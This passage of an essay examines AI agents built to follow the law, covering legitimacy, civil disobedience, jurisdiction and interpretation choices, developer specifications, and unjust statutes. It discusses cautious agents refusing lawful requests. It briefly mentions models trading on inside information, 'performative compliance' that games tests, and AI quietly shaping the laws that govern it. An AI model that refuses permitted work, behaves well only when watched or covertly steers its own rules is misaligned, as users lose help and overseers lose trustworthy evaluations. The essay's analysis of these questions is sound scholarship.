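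He gives two reasons why resistibility matters to legitimacy. Resistance is a last resort if someone captures the courts and the legislature. Not resisting is also a weak sign of consent, since people who could resist a government and choose not to are giving it at least minimal support. If he is right, a legislature's authority might not fully carry over when its laws are built into machines, because building them in removes some of the conditions that helped to justify that authority.

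Lazar allows that unbreakable rules may be legitimate. He thinks a right to govern implies a duty not to resist or interfere with the people who hold it, but not a duty to obey, since a government that worked entirely through design would not need obedience. This removes the objection to the fourth premise that authority makes no sense without somebody to obey it. But he also thinks unbreakable rules make the question of who may impose them more pressing, because such rules are easy to hide.

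Civil disobedience is the most familiar kind of resistance that an unbreakable rule prevents. In the Stanford post's examples, Rosa Parks never gets to the front of the bus, and Henry David Thoreau, who refused to pay a tax, finds it already deducted from his wages. Without an offence, the courts also have nothing to review. *The Value of Breaking the Law*, a 2013 post on the blog Schneier on Security, applies the point to ordinary lawbreaking. Minnesota legalised same-sex marriage that year, but its sodomy laws had effectively made homosexuality illegal until 2001. If the police had caught and jailed every offender since the 1850s, the reform would probably never have happened, presumably because few voters would have met a gay couple.

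Custers compares lawbreaking with genetic variation. Most mutations do a species no good, but a species without any cannot adapt. Similarly, most lawbreaking is merely harmful, but some shows legislators and judges that a rule no longer makes sense. Many Western countries stopped enforcing their blasphemy laws in the 1970s and 1980s, and some later repealed them. The comparison is loose, since a legislature can also learn from surveys or elections that a law is bad. But a trial often gets more attention than a survey, and a law that nobody can break leads to no trials.

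Christiano and Waldron might reply that people who engage in civil disobedience claim more than an equal say. This is a good reply if a majority can easily change the law, but it is less convincing if repeal takes a supermajority. The law's supporters then have the extra say, and breaking the law in public may be one of the few ways to get it reconsidered.

### Whose freedom a refusal reduces

The objection to building in law concerns the people who use an AI agent, so a defender can't answer it by pointing out that the agent has no autonomy of its own to respect. On this view, a government that stopped its citizens from even considering a crime would treat them as less than adults, but a developer who does this to an agent doesn't insult anybody. That seems right about present systems, though O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether future ones might have interests that the law should protect.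 Lazar likewise thinks the real target of alignment in general is the user, whose options it removes, although developers usually describe it as a way of governing the model.

How much freedom the user loses depends on what else she can do. The man in the speed-limited car has no other way to reach the hospital in time, but the manager whose agent refuses to write that the safety certificate is current can type the sentence himself. He loses the agent's help, as he would lose a human clerk's if the clerk refused, and he never had a right to the clerk's help. O'Keefe and colleagues note that under ordinary agency law, an agent has no duty to obey an unlawful instruction, and a contract to do something unlawful is unenforceable. So an agent that refuses to break the law doesn't deprive its principal of anything he was legally entitled to.

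The comparison with a clerk works less well as people do more through AI agents. If one clerk refuses, the next may agree, but a few companies' models may soon run most of the agents available. Suppose some tenants want to march through a city without a permit and accept that the police may arrest them. Today they need a friend with a printer and another with a van. If every print shop and van hire firm worked through law-following agents, the tenants might be unable to organise a march of any size, even though nobody had forbidden it. Custers gives a real example from contracts. Someone who objects to a clause in a paper contract can cross it out, sign the rest and send it back, but on a website she cannot continue until she ticks the box.

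Refusals also protect other people's freedom. The town has an interest in honest bids, and the health-data ban protects the pharmacist's customers more than it restricts her. In government, the argument from resistibility even starts to favour building law in. An aspiring dictator needs soldiers and officials to carry out illegal orders, and O'Keefe and colleagues regard the possibility that some will refuse as an important safeguard against tyranny. Replacing those people with loyal AI agents would remove the safeguard, while replacing them with law-following agents would preserve part of it. Law-following agents would restrict officials acting in office, who have no right to use public power illegally. But such agents might be more willing than people to carry out a valid but gravely unjust law.

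### Companies, emergencies and express permission

O'Keefe and colleagues also argue that legal systems have long built law into artificial actors. In Delaware, people can form a corporation only for lawful purposes, and courts can dissolve one that repeatedly breaks the law. Directors who intentionally cause their company to break the law breach their duty to the company. Governments bind themselves similarly. The American president must take care that the laws are faithfully executed, soldiers must disobey some unlawful orders, and the FBI generally will not employ convicted felons.

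These precedents show that a legislature may shape an artificial actor in advance instead of waiting to punish it. But in all of them, the artificial actor works through people who can still choose to break the law. A haulage company that exists only for lawful purposes can still have a driver who speeds to get an injured colleague to hospital. The precedents therefore support giving machines a strong general disposition to obey the law, but not making disobedience impossible.

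A disposition can include exceptions. Most legal systems excuse some lawbreaking in emergencies, under doctrines such as necessity, and an agent that reads the law can read these doctrines too. Custers suggests that a system that learns from data could recognise ambulances, or notice that a speeding driver is on the way to a hospital.

A machine has to decide before the event, usually on the user's word. Suppose that in every 10,000 trips, 10 drivers have a real emergency and another 190 are merely late but would claim an emergency if that released the speed limiter. Accepting every claim would let 200 drivers speed, 95% of them lying, while rejecting every claim would fail the 10 who need to speed. Courts do better mainly because they judge afterwards, when they can ask the hospital who arrived that night.

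A designer could copy this by letting any driver override the limiter and recording each override. A driver with a good reason would override it and explain later, while most of the 190 would probably decide that five minutes wasn't worth a certain fine of 200. The override would also allow some civil disobedience, because a protester could break the law openly and accept the consequences. A necessity defence usually can't allow this, because she thinks the law itself is wrong and isn't asking for an exception to it.

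It would be absurd to let users override every law. An agent that forged safety certificates whenever its user pressed a button and accepted responsibility would still be an AI henchman, even if it kept better records. So somebody has to decide which laws an agent should treat as absolute and which its user may override. O'Keefe and colleagues leave this open. They ask when an agent should be able to do something it predicts may be illegal, and answer "probably not 'never'", partly because legal systems seem to need some disobedience to develop.

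A legislature could make this decision itself, and legislatures already make similar ones. Custers notes that Article 25 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to design their systems to protect personal data, and that both the EU and the United States require phone and internet companies to build networks that police can tap. If parliament passed a statute requiring cars to obey the speed limit unless the driver overrode the limiter, nobody could complain that parliament had expected looser enforcement. The statute would have the same authority as any other, at least on views that base authority on people having an equal say. Lazar's worry about resistance would still apply to rules without an override, but people could argue about the design in public before it took effect.

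Without such a statute, the fourth premise is only partly true. A developer who builds in existing law takes the content of the rule from a legislature but decides how strictly to apply it. For fraud, that decision adds little, because the legislature wanted no fraud at all and a user can still act without the agent if it refuses. For speed limits, and for the many minor rules that officials enforce with discretion, most of what the user experiences comes from the developer's decision. In those cases, the claim that law has a more legitimate source than a company's own values is much weaker.

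### The bad man and the internal point of view

How much a built-in rule differs from an ordinary one also depends on how the machine treats it. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. wrote in 1897 that anyone who wants to know what the law is should look at it from the viewpoint of a "bad man" who cares only about the material consequences of his actions. To a bad man, the speed limit means a cost of 2 per trip. The British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart thought this left out the many people who take what he called the internal point of view, accepting a rule as a standard for their own behaviour and other people's. Someone who accepts the speed limit in this way keeps to it when there are no cameras, criticises people who don't, and regards her own speeding as a fault even if nobody notices.

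O'Keefe and colleagues compare the AI henchman to Holmes's bad man, but the henchman is harder to deter. The bad man fears being punished himself, whereas the law can influence a henchman only by penalizing its principal. O'Keefe and colleagues also mention the philosopher David Luban's distinction between the bad man and a "very bad man", who breaks his contract, refuses to pay the penalty and obstructs anyone trying to collect it. By that distinction, the henchman is closer to the very bad man.

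Hart's alternative is attractive for an AI agent. Kolt suggests that an agent with the internal point of view would comply even without sanctions, and might respect a law's purpose instead of looking for loopholes. Whether a machine can really accept a rule is controversial, but O'Keefe and colleagues ask only that it behave as if it does. That is probably enough for the town that receives the paving firm's bid.

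The speed-limited car fits neither description, because it doesn't use the rule to decide anything. An output filter that blocks forbidden words is much the same. An agent that reads the fraud statute, compares it with the draft bid and declines to send the bid is much closer to Hart's law-abiding citizen. It may also be able to tell its user which law it is applying and why. The user could then dispute its reasoning, which would preserve some of the publicity that Lazar values. Brownsword's contrast between rules and technological management therefore counts more heavily against filters and hard-coded limits than against agents that reason about law.

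But the internal point of view doesn't include a belief that the law is morally legitimate. O'Keefe and colleagues quote Scott Shapiro, who says that people can accept rules, in Hart's sense, without accepting "their moral legitimacy". An agent with this attitude would follow a general's decrees as readily as a parliament's statutes, unless its designers gave it some way to distinguish them. So if anything makes the agent's conduct legitimate, it is the standing of the particular law that the developer chose, not the agent's disposition to obey law.

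### Asking models about obedience

Researchers now have some evidence about how AI models describe their own attitude to law. In *Why AIs (Might) Obey the Law*, featured in Legal Theory Blog's *Download of the Week* (2026), Pratik Sachdeva and Noam Kolt adapted Tyler's survey of people in Chicago and gave it to nine AI models. They asked about compliance and four things that might explain it: fear of punishment, personal morality, the disapproval of peers, and a sense of obligation to obey the law.

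In the first of three studies, the models answered as if they were human respondents. Their answers were mostly alike and broadly similar to those of Tyler's average respondent, but they differed sharply on the obligation to obey. In the second, Sachdeva and Kolt gave the models backgrounds, such as a race or a gender. This changed the answers substantially, often exaggerating patterns Tyler had found among people and sometimes reproducing stereotypes. In the third, the models answered as themselves, about tasks that AI models can carry out. All reported almost complete compliance with the law. Some expressed a strong sense of obligation, while others were more neutral.

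The third study is the most relevant to law-following AI, but it is easy to overinterpret. It records what a model writes when asked about its attitudes, and developers train models partly on how such answers sound. A model could report near-perfect compliance in a survey and still trade on inside information, which some AI systems have done in experiments. Tyler's respondents could also misreport their behaviour, but they were at least remembering things they had done, whereas a model answering about hypothetical tasks is predicting what it would do.

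The second study suggests a further problem. If a model's attitude to law changes when a researcher assigns it a different race or gender, its answers may reflect the role it is playing more than any settled disposition. A business that deploys an agent also assigns it a role, which might change the agent's attitude to law too.

The third study also cannot show which attitudes make models comply. Tyler could look for causes because some Chicagoans obeyed the law more than others. If reported compliance is nearly complete for all nine models, differences in attitude have hardly any variation to explain. The models with a strong sense of obligation may be more reliable under pressure than the neutral ones, or obligation may make no difference.

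The surveys are still useful for showing that models from the same period describe the duty to obey differently, which may reflect different choices by their developers. Repeating the survey could also reveal whether a new version's answers have changed. But even if a model consistently expressed respect for the law, its answers would be evidence only of something like perceived legitimacy.

Behavioural experiments are better suited to finding out why models comply. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* turns three theories of human compliance into hypotheses about AI agents. If deterrence explains their compliance, they should obey more often as the penalty becomes larger or more likely, and the wording of the rule should not matter. If legitimacy explains it, their compliance should depend on who issued the rule. An agent with something like Hart's internal point of view should follow the rule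 even when breaking it would help its user and nobody appears to be watching.

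## Who selects, interprets and updates the law that is built in

Even if an AI agent always obeyed the laws it knew, somebody would still have to decide which laws it should obey, what they mean where the wording is unclear, and what happens when they change. Courts and legislatures make most of these decisions in public, and people who lose in court can usually appeal. For an AI system, the developer makes them or leaves them to the model.

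According to Kolt and colleagues, the main design decisions a developer has to make are which jurisdiction's law applies, which areas of law to include, how to interpret them, how much assurance of compliance to aim for, and whether to enforce compliance through technical measures or legal sanctions. Legislators rarely considered any of this when they passed the laws. To the extent that the developer's decisions change what the agent does, the norm it follows is partly the developer's.

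### A prescription that crosses state lines

Suppose a doctor at a New York clinic asks an AI agent to have abortion pills posted to a patient in Texas. The agent's developer is in California, and the request happens to run on a server in Oklahoma. Texas and Oklahoma ban nearly all abortions. New York allows them and protects its doctors from other states' penalties for prescribing the pills remotely.

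An agent could follow the law of the place where the developer, the server, the user or the affected person is. The server's location is the easiest to reject, because the company might send the same request to a server in Oregon a minute later. Using the developer's location would let a company change the law for all its customers by moving its head office. The agent would follow New York law if it used the user's location, and Texas law if it used the affected person's. The two states also disagree about who the affected person is, since Texas counts the fetus.

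Human officials have not settled the matter either. In February 2025, a Texas judge ordered a New York doctor to pay more than $100,000 for prescribing abortion pills to a patient in Texas. The next month, a county clerk in New York refused to file the judgment.

A cautious developer might tell its agent to do nothing when laws disagree. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets this default for conflicts between the company's own highest-level principles. But New York permits the prescription and does not require it, so an agent that refuses to help breaks no law anywhere. A policy of inaction therefore always favours the state that forbids something over the state that allows it. Under this policy, Texas voters would overrule the New York legislature's decision inside a New York clinic.

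Lawyers have a body of doctrine for such cases, called conflict of laws, and Kolt and colleagues suggest that AI systems could apply it. An agent might use location data, information about its user and any contract that names the governing law to identify the jurisdiction, then consult a regularly updated database of that jurisdiction's law. This is sensible, but someone still has to choose which law applies. American states have different conflict-of-laws rules, so the agent needs to choose one state's rules before it can determine which state's law governs. And if a contract names the governing law, the company that drafted it has usually made that choice.

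Kolt and colleagues ask whether legislators, courts, developers or users should have the authority to decide, and leave the question open. For now, developers mostly decide by default. Outsiders can seldom check how they do it, because companies don't publish detailed information about the role of law in their designs.

### Choosing from the statute book

The developer also has to choose which areas of law to build in. Kolt and colleagues' options include private law, such as agency, tort and property law, and public law, such as criminal, constitutional and international law. O'Keefe and his co-authors would start with the laws that prevent the worst harms. A company may have other priorities. One of the three goals OpenAI gave for its models in its 2025 specification was to "Maintain OpenAI's license to operate by protecting it from legal and reputational harm".

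Even without any bad intent, a developer has reason to be strictest about the laws under which it could be sued. OpenAI made respect for intellectual property one of its highest-level rules, and its examples include refusing to print the lyrics of a song. With similar priorities, a paving firm's AI agent might refuse to copy a rival's brochure but help the manager underpay his crew. The agent would be following laws that a legislature made, but the developer would have selected them, and no legislature would have passed that selection.

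Selecting which rules to build in can also undo a compromise. Suppose a law made it easier for employers to dismiss workers in return for higher severance pay. If an AI agent that runs a personnel department has learned the new dismissal procedure but not the severance rules, it will use the easier procedure without paying workers the higher severance.

### Two readings of "sell"

After choosing a law, the developer has to decide how the agent should read it. Textualists interpret a statute by the plain meaning of its words and give no weight to what legislators intended. Purposivists look for the reading that best serves the statute's original purpose.

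Suppose the ban on selling health data consists of one sentence: "No person may sell a patient's health data without that patient's written consent." A data broker offers the pharmacist a year's free software in exchange for her customer list. A textualist agent might well arrange the deal, because people don't ordinarily call a swap a sale. A purposivist agent would refuse, since the swap would expose patients' private information just as a sale would.

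A few years later the pharmacist retires and wants to sell the shop, including its records, to another pharmacist who will go on filling the same prescriptions. This time the textualist agent refuses to draft the contract, because the price covers the records and 4,000 patients haven't signed anything. The purposivist agent drafts it, reasoning that the legislature was worried about brokers and that patients are safer if their records stay with the shop. Neither method is consistently stricter, so a developer can't avoid the choice by being cautious.

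Judges also disagree about how to interpret the law, but different judges hear different cases, and a higher court can correct them. A developer that chooses one method gives every pharmacy that uses its system the same reading on the same day, possibly before any court has considered the question. In their report on the Cambridge workshop, O'Keefe and colleagues note that the choice between textualism and purposivism affects who gains and who loses, for instance when a rule divides benefits between consumers and corporations. They think designers have to make that choice explicitly.

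A developer could try to avoid choosing a method of interpretation by having the agent predict what a court would do, which O'Keefe and colleagues think may be a crucial task for law-following AI. If the judges were textualists, the agent would interpret the law as they do. This is better than picking a favourite theory because it leaves interpretation to judges. Its weakness is that judges often omit from their opinions some of the reasoning that led to the decision, and those opinions are much of what a model learns from.

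Predicting the law also depends on courts continuing to decide cases. Suppose agents estimate a 70% chance that a court would forbid the sale of the pharmacist's records, and all of them refuse to draft such contracts. Few pharmacists would then sell their records, so hardly any disputes would reach a judge, and the estimate would become the law in practice even if it was wrong.

### How much compliance is enough

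A developer can aim for a formal guarantee that the agent will never break a rule, or only for a high probability that it won't. A guarantee requires a rule that a computer can check exactly, which can make it less faithful to the legislature than it sounds. For example, if the legislature didn't list the database fields that count as "health data", someone else has to do so before a developer can guarantee that an agent never sells such data.

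AI systems will therefore follow most rules only with some probability. If a pharmacy's agent makes 5,000 decisions a year that raise a legal question and gets 99.9% of them right, it breaks the law five times a year. Across 20,000 pharmacies, that is 100,000 violations. Human pharmacists may do much worse, and a legislature might be happy with this rate. But legislatures have usually not considered the question, so the developer decides what error rate is acceptable.

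Measuring the rate also takes many trials. To be 95% confident that an agent breaks a particular law less than 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 independent trials without a violation. For a rate below 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000. Kolt and colleagues point out that language-model agents can respond differently to the same request, so researchers may have to repeat their tests under several settings. Hernandez Delgado raises a worse problem, "performative compliance", in which an agent behaves lawfully because it has recognised that someone is testing it. If that happens, even 3,000 clean trials reveal very little about how it behaves in actual use.

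The most impressive published results measure legal skill. O'Keefe and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored almost twenty percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, a standard set of legal tasks. GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. These scores don't measure how often a model would break the law while doing other work.

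Tests of compliance itself are newer and narrower. Several that Kolt and colleagues cite cover particular regulations, such as the European Union's data protection regulation and its AI Act. A good score on one of these would not justify much confidence that a system obeys fraud or employment law. Kolt and colleagues want tests that give agents ordinary tasks, such as building a website, and check whether they break the law along the way. They also want researchers to give people comparable tasks, to show whether a score of 99.9% is good or poor.

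### What developers have written about obeying the law

OpenAI's specification shows how much a company can change a legal rule without any change in the law. In May 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* gave the rule as "Comply with applicable laws" and explained that a model "should not promote, facilitate, or engage in illegal activity". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* that this went well beyond American law, pointing out that tips on shoplifting are generally protected speech in the United States. He thought OpenAI could reasonably refuse to give such tips, but should not pretend that the law required it to.

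By February 2025 OpenAI had narrowed the rule. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* quotes a version that forbids the model to engage in illegal activity itself. The October 2025 version has a separate rule against facilitating or encouraging "illicit" behaviour. Separating the rules was an improvement because it distinguished what the law forbids from what OpenAI would rather not help with. Training on the first version would have taught a model to treat OpenAI's own caution as a requirement of the law.

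The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it has reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Obedience to law is not one of the five, but it remains one of the purposes of the "root" rules, which neither users nor the businesses that build on OpenAI's models can override. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that OpenAI's explanation of what root rules are for now puts more emphasis on "violating applicable laws" and less on physical harm, which he thinks is a change for the worse.

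Mowshowitz also notes that the Spec is still the only source of root rules. This matters for the argument from legitimacy because it leaves legislatures with no place of their own in the chain of command. Under the 2025 version, text that a model finds with a tool, such as a web search, has no authority unless a higher-level instruction gives it some. If an agent looks up the fraud statute, the statute therefore has the same standing as any other search result, and it binds the agent only because OpenAI has told its models not to break laws.

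This arrangement is sensible because without it, anyone could control an agent by posting a fake statute online. Human organisations also tell new employees to obey the law, but those employees already had a legal duty to do so. The agent has no legal duties, so if OpenAI deleted the instruction, no other instruction in the chain of command would require it to obey the law.

The examples in a specification can matter as much as its rules. OpenAI's specification in 2025 included two examples about an advertisement for a roommate in Brooklyn. According to them, a model should leave out "No white people" but should write "No parents" if the user asks for it. A single sentence of the federal Fair Housing Act forbids housing advertisements that express a preference based on race or on having children at home. Courts may disagree about whether the Act covers roommates at all. A federal appeals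 court for the western states held in 2012 that it doesn't, but its rulings don't bind courts in New York. Either way, the Act gives no obvious reason to treat the two advertisements differently. Many people would agree with OpenAI's distinction, but it comes from the company's own rule about hateful content rather than from the Act.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution gives law a less definite position, outside the hard constraints. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Anthropic's original constitution borrowed from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. According to Kolt and colleagues, the revised version no longer incorporates such texts, though it still draws on legal principles. A model trained on it may obey the law very reliably, but how it weighs a law against its other values depends more on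 its own judgement, which Anthropic's training has shaped.

Neither document reliably describes what models do. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company describes its role as writing the Model Spec, setting the boundaries and training models to respect them. Other businesses direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. Legislatures and courts can influence all of these parties, but they have no part in writing the Model Spec.

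### Keeping up with repeal

When a legislature or a court changes the law, the change still has to reach the model. If parliament repeals a Sunday closing act, the model's training data may include a century of cases in which courts fined shopkeepers, but only a few news reports of the repeal. Unless the model looks up the current statute, it could keep refusing to open a shop on Sundays.

Retrieving the law each time it is needed is faster and cheaper than retraining, and a developer that takes updating seriously will probably do both. But the developer decides how quickly to act. It may respond within a day to a new law that carries heavy fines, yet take a year to remove a restriction if it has no financial incentive to do so.

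Companies can revise their own documents much faster than parliaments can revise statutes. OpenAI also changed its Spec on 18 August 2026, only ten weeks before the October version, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). Speed is useful when a company is correcting a mistake, but people who have just worked out how a model interprets their rights may find that the interpretation has changed without the debate and vote that normally precede a change in the law.

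### The general's memorandum

The choice of interpreter matters most when someone wants to misuse state power. In *Hard cases for AI behavioural design*, Davidson (2026) imagines a General Rennick, who commands an army corps of autonomous vehicles, drones and robots through an AI system. Rennick orders the system to secure the Capitol in Washington. To show that the order is legal, he presents a memorandum from the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department whose legal opinions are treated as binding within the executive branch.

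The system has good reason to think the memorandum is authentic. Its argument is that the Insurrection Act, which allows the president to use troops inside the country in some emergencies, permits what Rennick has ordered. The AI system assesses the legal reasoning as unsound and has no other evidence that anyone has invoked the Act. The office's new head is an associate of the general, but the system has no information about this.

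If the system defers to the memorandum, it may help carry out a coup. The general would have no human soldiers to refuse his orders, and the machines would always accept the office's opinion, so he would only need to get a friend appointed to run the office. Building in deference would therefore make a small legal office one of the most valuable targets in the country.

If the system refuses, it puts its own reading of the law above that of an official body authorised to interpret it. No voter or elected official chose the system to interpret the Insurrection Act. The company that trained its legal judgement would gain something like a veto over the army. And if the memorandum is correct and the Capitol is under attack, a confident mistake by the system could leave it undefended.

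This case is easier than it looks because the Insurrection Act gives its powers to the president, who must issue a proclamation ordering the insurgents to disperse. The system can ask to see the proclamation. If there isn't one, it can decline to move on that basis, without claiming to understand the law better than the office does. The office's opinions also don't bind the courts, so a system that followed the law would not treat the memorandum as final.

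The dilemma returns if the president has issued the proclamation and the only dispute is whether the situation justifies it. A designer could require a second institution, such as a court, to confirm any order to use force against the government's own buildings or people. Conspirators would then have to control both institutions, but an army defending against a real attack would have to wait for a judge. Whoever chose the second institution would also be redesigning the separation of powers, which a legislature or constitutional convention has the authority to do and a software company does not.

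Milder versions of this problem will be common. If the manager of the paving firm can choose the "Counselor" O'Keefe's agent consults in doubtful cases, he can look for one who will write that a certificate remains "current" until someone inspects it.

### When AI helps write the law

The argument from legitimacy assumes that people make the law and AI systems follow it. But AI systems are beginning to help make the law too, because people use them to draft legislation, interpret legal texts and write judicial opinions. Kolt and colleagues worry that AI systems could end up writing the law that governs them.

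This could happen without any system trying to take power. Suppose a ministry asks a model to draft a bill on when AI agents need a person's approval, and the model proposes requiring it for "material" transactions. Legislators read the 200-page bill with the help of summaries from the same model, see nothing wrong and pass it. A developer then builds the statute into its agents, which run on that model and interpret "material" narrowly. When parliament reviews the law three years later, the ministry uses the model to analyse how well the law has worked.

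People approved every step, but a slight preference for fewer interruptions that the AI system acquired in training could have influenced each one. Kolt and colleagues compare this with regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator, and with what the sociologist Lauren Edelman called legal endogeneity, in which organisations come to determine the meaning of the laws meant to control them.

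Nay wants people to write the law without significant help from AI, and AI systems to learn how to interpret it. He argues that the constraints on AI would then still come from people, however capable the systems become, and that human courts could settle any question about what those constraints mean.

Legislators have always voted for bills that other people wrote, including lobbyists for the industries concerned. On Waldron's view, a statute gets its authority from the vote, so it shouldn't matter whether a clerk, a lobbyist or a model drafted it. This argument works only if legislators can find out what they are voting for. When a lobbyist drafts a bill, they can ask a rival lobbyist what is wrong with it. If both lobbyists and the legislators' own staff use the same few models, nobody may notice an assumption that the models share.

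Nay's rule would be difficult to enforce, since nobody can easily tell whether a civil servant wrote a clause unaided. It also leaves out interpretation, which is partly a way of making law, as it was when judges developed the law of negligence. If AI agents have read the word "material" in the same way ten million times before the first case reaches a court, the judge will face an established practice that businesses rely on. A demand for human lawmaking should therefore extend to the important questions of interpretation. Kolt and colleagues come closer to this when they suggest limiting AI's role in lawmaking and leaving consequential legal decisions to humans.

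### Disclosure, courts, certification and votes

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Kolt and colleagues propose that outside researchers should have a right to see the specifications and system prompts that companies actually use, with trade secrets removed if necessary, and that companies should reveal decisions such as which jurisdiction's law an agent follows. OpenAI already publishes its Spec, though it acknowledged in 2025 that the public version might leave out some details. Publication lets people discover that "No parents" is acceptable and "No white people" isn't, and complain if they disagree. It gives them no power to change the rules, so by itself it restores very little of the law's legitimacy. But the other remedies depend on it, because people can't challenge decisions they don't know about.

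Courts could restore more, because interpreting statutes is already their job. If a judge ruled that a pharmacist may sell her records along with her shop, the developer could correct every copy of the agent within days, much faster than retraining thousands of human clerks. But getting the question before a judge would be difficult. If an agent wrongly refused to draft the contract, the pharmacist would probably have no legal claim, because she never had a right to its help. A legislature might need to let users, or other people affected by an agent's actions, ask a court to rule on how the agent interprets a law, though courts would still hear only the disputes that somebody could afford to bring.

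Under certification, a public body would check AI agents before anyone uses them. Kolt and colleagues suggest requiring it in high-risk areas. Hernandez Delgado uses Spanish finance as a model, where an investment fund can't operate until the National Securities Market Commission has reviewed its prospectus and risk controls. An AI agent could need similar approval, and a new review after a major retraining or a jump in its abilities. A regulator that acts under a statute has a better claim than a company to decide how many violations to tolerate.

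But a certificate is only as reliable as the tests behind it, and an agent that recognises a test can pass without meeting the standard. The regulator's authority is also delegated. If a legislature tells it only to ensure that agents are "adequately law-abiding", the regulator makes most of the important decisions, much as successive attorneys general did when Congress left them to decide which sex offenders had to register.

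A vote of the legislature would restore the most legitimacy. Parliament could pass a statute that fixed how agents choose between jurisdictions, listed the areas of law they must follow, set the highest acceptable rate of violations and specified which officials' opinions they must accept. It couldn't approve every answer a model gives or debate a new specification every ten weeks, so developers would still have to use their judgement, but within limits set by elected representatives. Some parliaments already legislate about interpretation. Britain's Interpretation Act 1978, for example, sets out how courts should read many common expressions in other statutes.

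Such an act would have this authority only over people whose representatives had voted on it. New York could pass a statute requiring the clinic's agent to follow New York law, while Texas passed one requiring the same agent to follow Texas law. Congress could resolve the conflict, since the doctor and the patient can both vote in congressional elections, but its members would first have to agree on abortion policy.

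## Unjust laws and wrongs that the law permits

Congress has settled a moral conflict between the states before. In September 1850 it passed the Fugitive Slave Act as one of several bargains between the free and slave states. Under the Act, a slaveholder could bring a captured person before a federal commissioner, who decided the claim without a jury and could not hear the captured person's testimony. The commissioner earned ten dollars for sending someone into slavery and five for letting them go. A marshal who refused to carry out a warrant faced a fine of a thousand dollars. Anyone who hid a fugitive faced a fine of up to a thousand dollars and up to six months in prison.

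The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 met the criteria that O'Keefe and colleagues cite to explain why law is legitimate. Two elected houses voted for it, the president signed it, and in 1859 the Supreme Court upheld it unanimously. A defender can rightly reply that a country with over three million slaves was not a republic in any sense that matters, but countries where every adult can vote also pass unjust laws. The Act is a useful test because hardly anyone now disputes that it was wrong. It also exposes a gap in the argument from legitimacy, which supports following legitimate laws, whereas a law-following agent checks only whether a law is valid.

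An AI agent that simply followed the law would have helped return people who had escaped from slavery. Suppose a marshal in Boston orders his AI agent to find a man who has escaped from slavery in Virginia. A law-following AI refuses illegal orders, but this order is legal, so the agent searches the shipping records and boarding-house registers and finds him. If the man's friends ask an agent of the same kind to get him to Canada, it refuses, because helping him escape is a crime.

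O'Keefe and colleagues defend a less simple agent than this. They would not require agents to obey every law, and they would let agents do some moral reasoning of their own. Kolt and colleagues think a well-aligned AI system clearly would not comply with laws that support slavery or genocide. It is harder to say how an agent would recognise such a law and what it should do next.

### Whether a wicked statute is law

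German courts faced a similar problem after 1945. A justice department clerk named Puttfarken had informed on a merchant, Göttig, for writing on a lavatory wall that Hitler was a mass murderer and to blame for the war. A court sentenced Göttig to death. After the war, another court gave Puttfarken life imprisonment as an accomplice to murder, which implied that the judges who condemned Göttig were murderers even though they had followed legal procedure.

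In *Statutory Lawlessness and Supra-Statutory Law* (1946), Gustav Radbruch, a legal philosopher and former German minister of justice, used this case to ask when a statute stops being binding. He blamed legal positivism, the view that a law's validity does not depend on its moral merit, for leaving German lawyers "defenceless" against statutes that were themselves criminal. But he did not think judges should ignore every unjust law. He argued that any statute creates some legal certainty, and that certainty is part of justice because justice requires the law to mean the same thing everywhere.

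Under what is now called Radbruch's formula, enacted law normally prevails even if it is unjust, but it must give way when its conflict with justice reaches "such an intolerable degree" that the statute is flawed law. Radbruch added that a statute is not law at all if lawmakers didn't even attempt justice and deliberately betrayed equality in making it.

H.L.A. Hart rejected this solution in a lecture that the *Harvard Law Review* published in 1958. He thought a wicked statute could be valid law that people should sometimes disobey. He discussed a woman who had got rid of her husband by reporting his remarks about Hitler. In Hart's view, post-war Germany should either have let her go or have passed an openly retroactive statute to punish her. He argued that declaring that the Nazi statute had never been law would hide that punishing her meant sacrificing another important principle. Hart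 also doubted that positivism made lawyers obedient, since Jeremy Bentham, one of its founders, had been among the fiercest critics of English law.

Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, replied in the same volume that Hart could not explain why anybody owes loyalty to law. Fuller argued that making law has its own morality, which requires rules to be public, reasonably clear and made in advance, and officials to follow them. The Nazis had used secret statutes, retroactively legalised dozens of political killings, and let judges disregard a statute's wording when it suited the party. Fuller concluded that much of what they called law did not deserve the name, because of how they made and applied it as well as what it said.

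Fuller's tests count much more strongly against Nazi law than against the Fugitive Slave Act. Congress published the Act in advance, its meaning was fairly clear, and officials applied it largely as written. The ban on testimony and the commissioner's fees were grossly unfair, but they were not secret or retroactive. A regime can therefore meet most of Fuller's requirements while using its laws to return people to slavery.

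Radbruch's formula does better, because a statute that returns people to slavery and forbids them to speak at their own hearings is about as clear a betrayal of equality as one could find. But American courts did not use the formula, so an agent predicting a court's ruling would have expected the man to be sent back to Virginia. The formula would have helped him only if the agent had applied it against the courts.

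On Hart's view, the agent would conclude that the Act was law, and would then need a separate test for whether it was too evil to obey. So whichever philosopher is right, somebody has to build a moral judgement into the agent. Hart's version has the practical advantage of candour. If the agent told the marshal "this is not law", it would contradict every court that could hear his case. If it instead said "this is law, and I will not help with it", it would be obvious that the refusal rested on someone's moral judgement, and people could then ask whose.

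### Three designs for the agent

A developer could build an agent that obeys all valid laws, one that disobeys only extremely unjust laws, or one that neither enforces nor obstructs such laws. In Boston, these three agents would have behaved as follows.

| Design | The marshal asks it to find the man | The man's friends ask it to hide him |
|---|---|---|
| Obey all valid law | Finds him | Refuses |
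| Disobey extreme injustice | Refuses | Hides him |
| Neither enforce nor obstruct | Refuses | Refuses |

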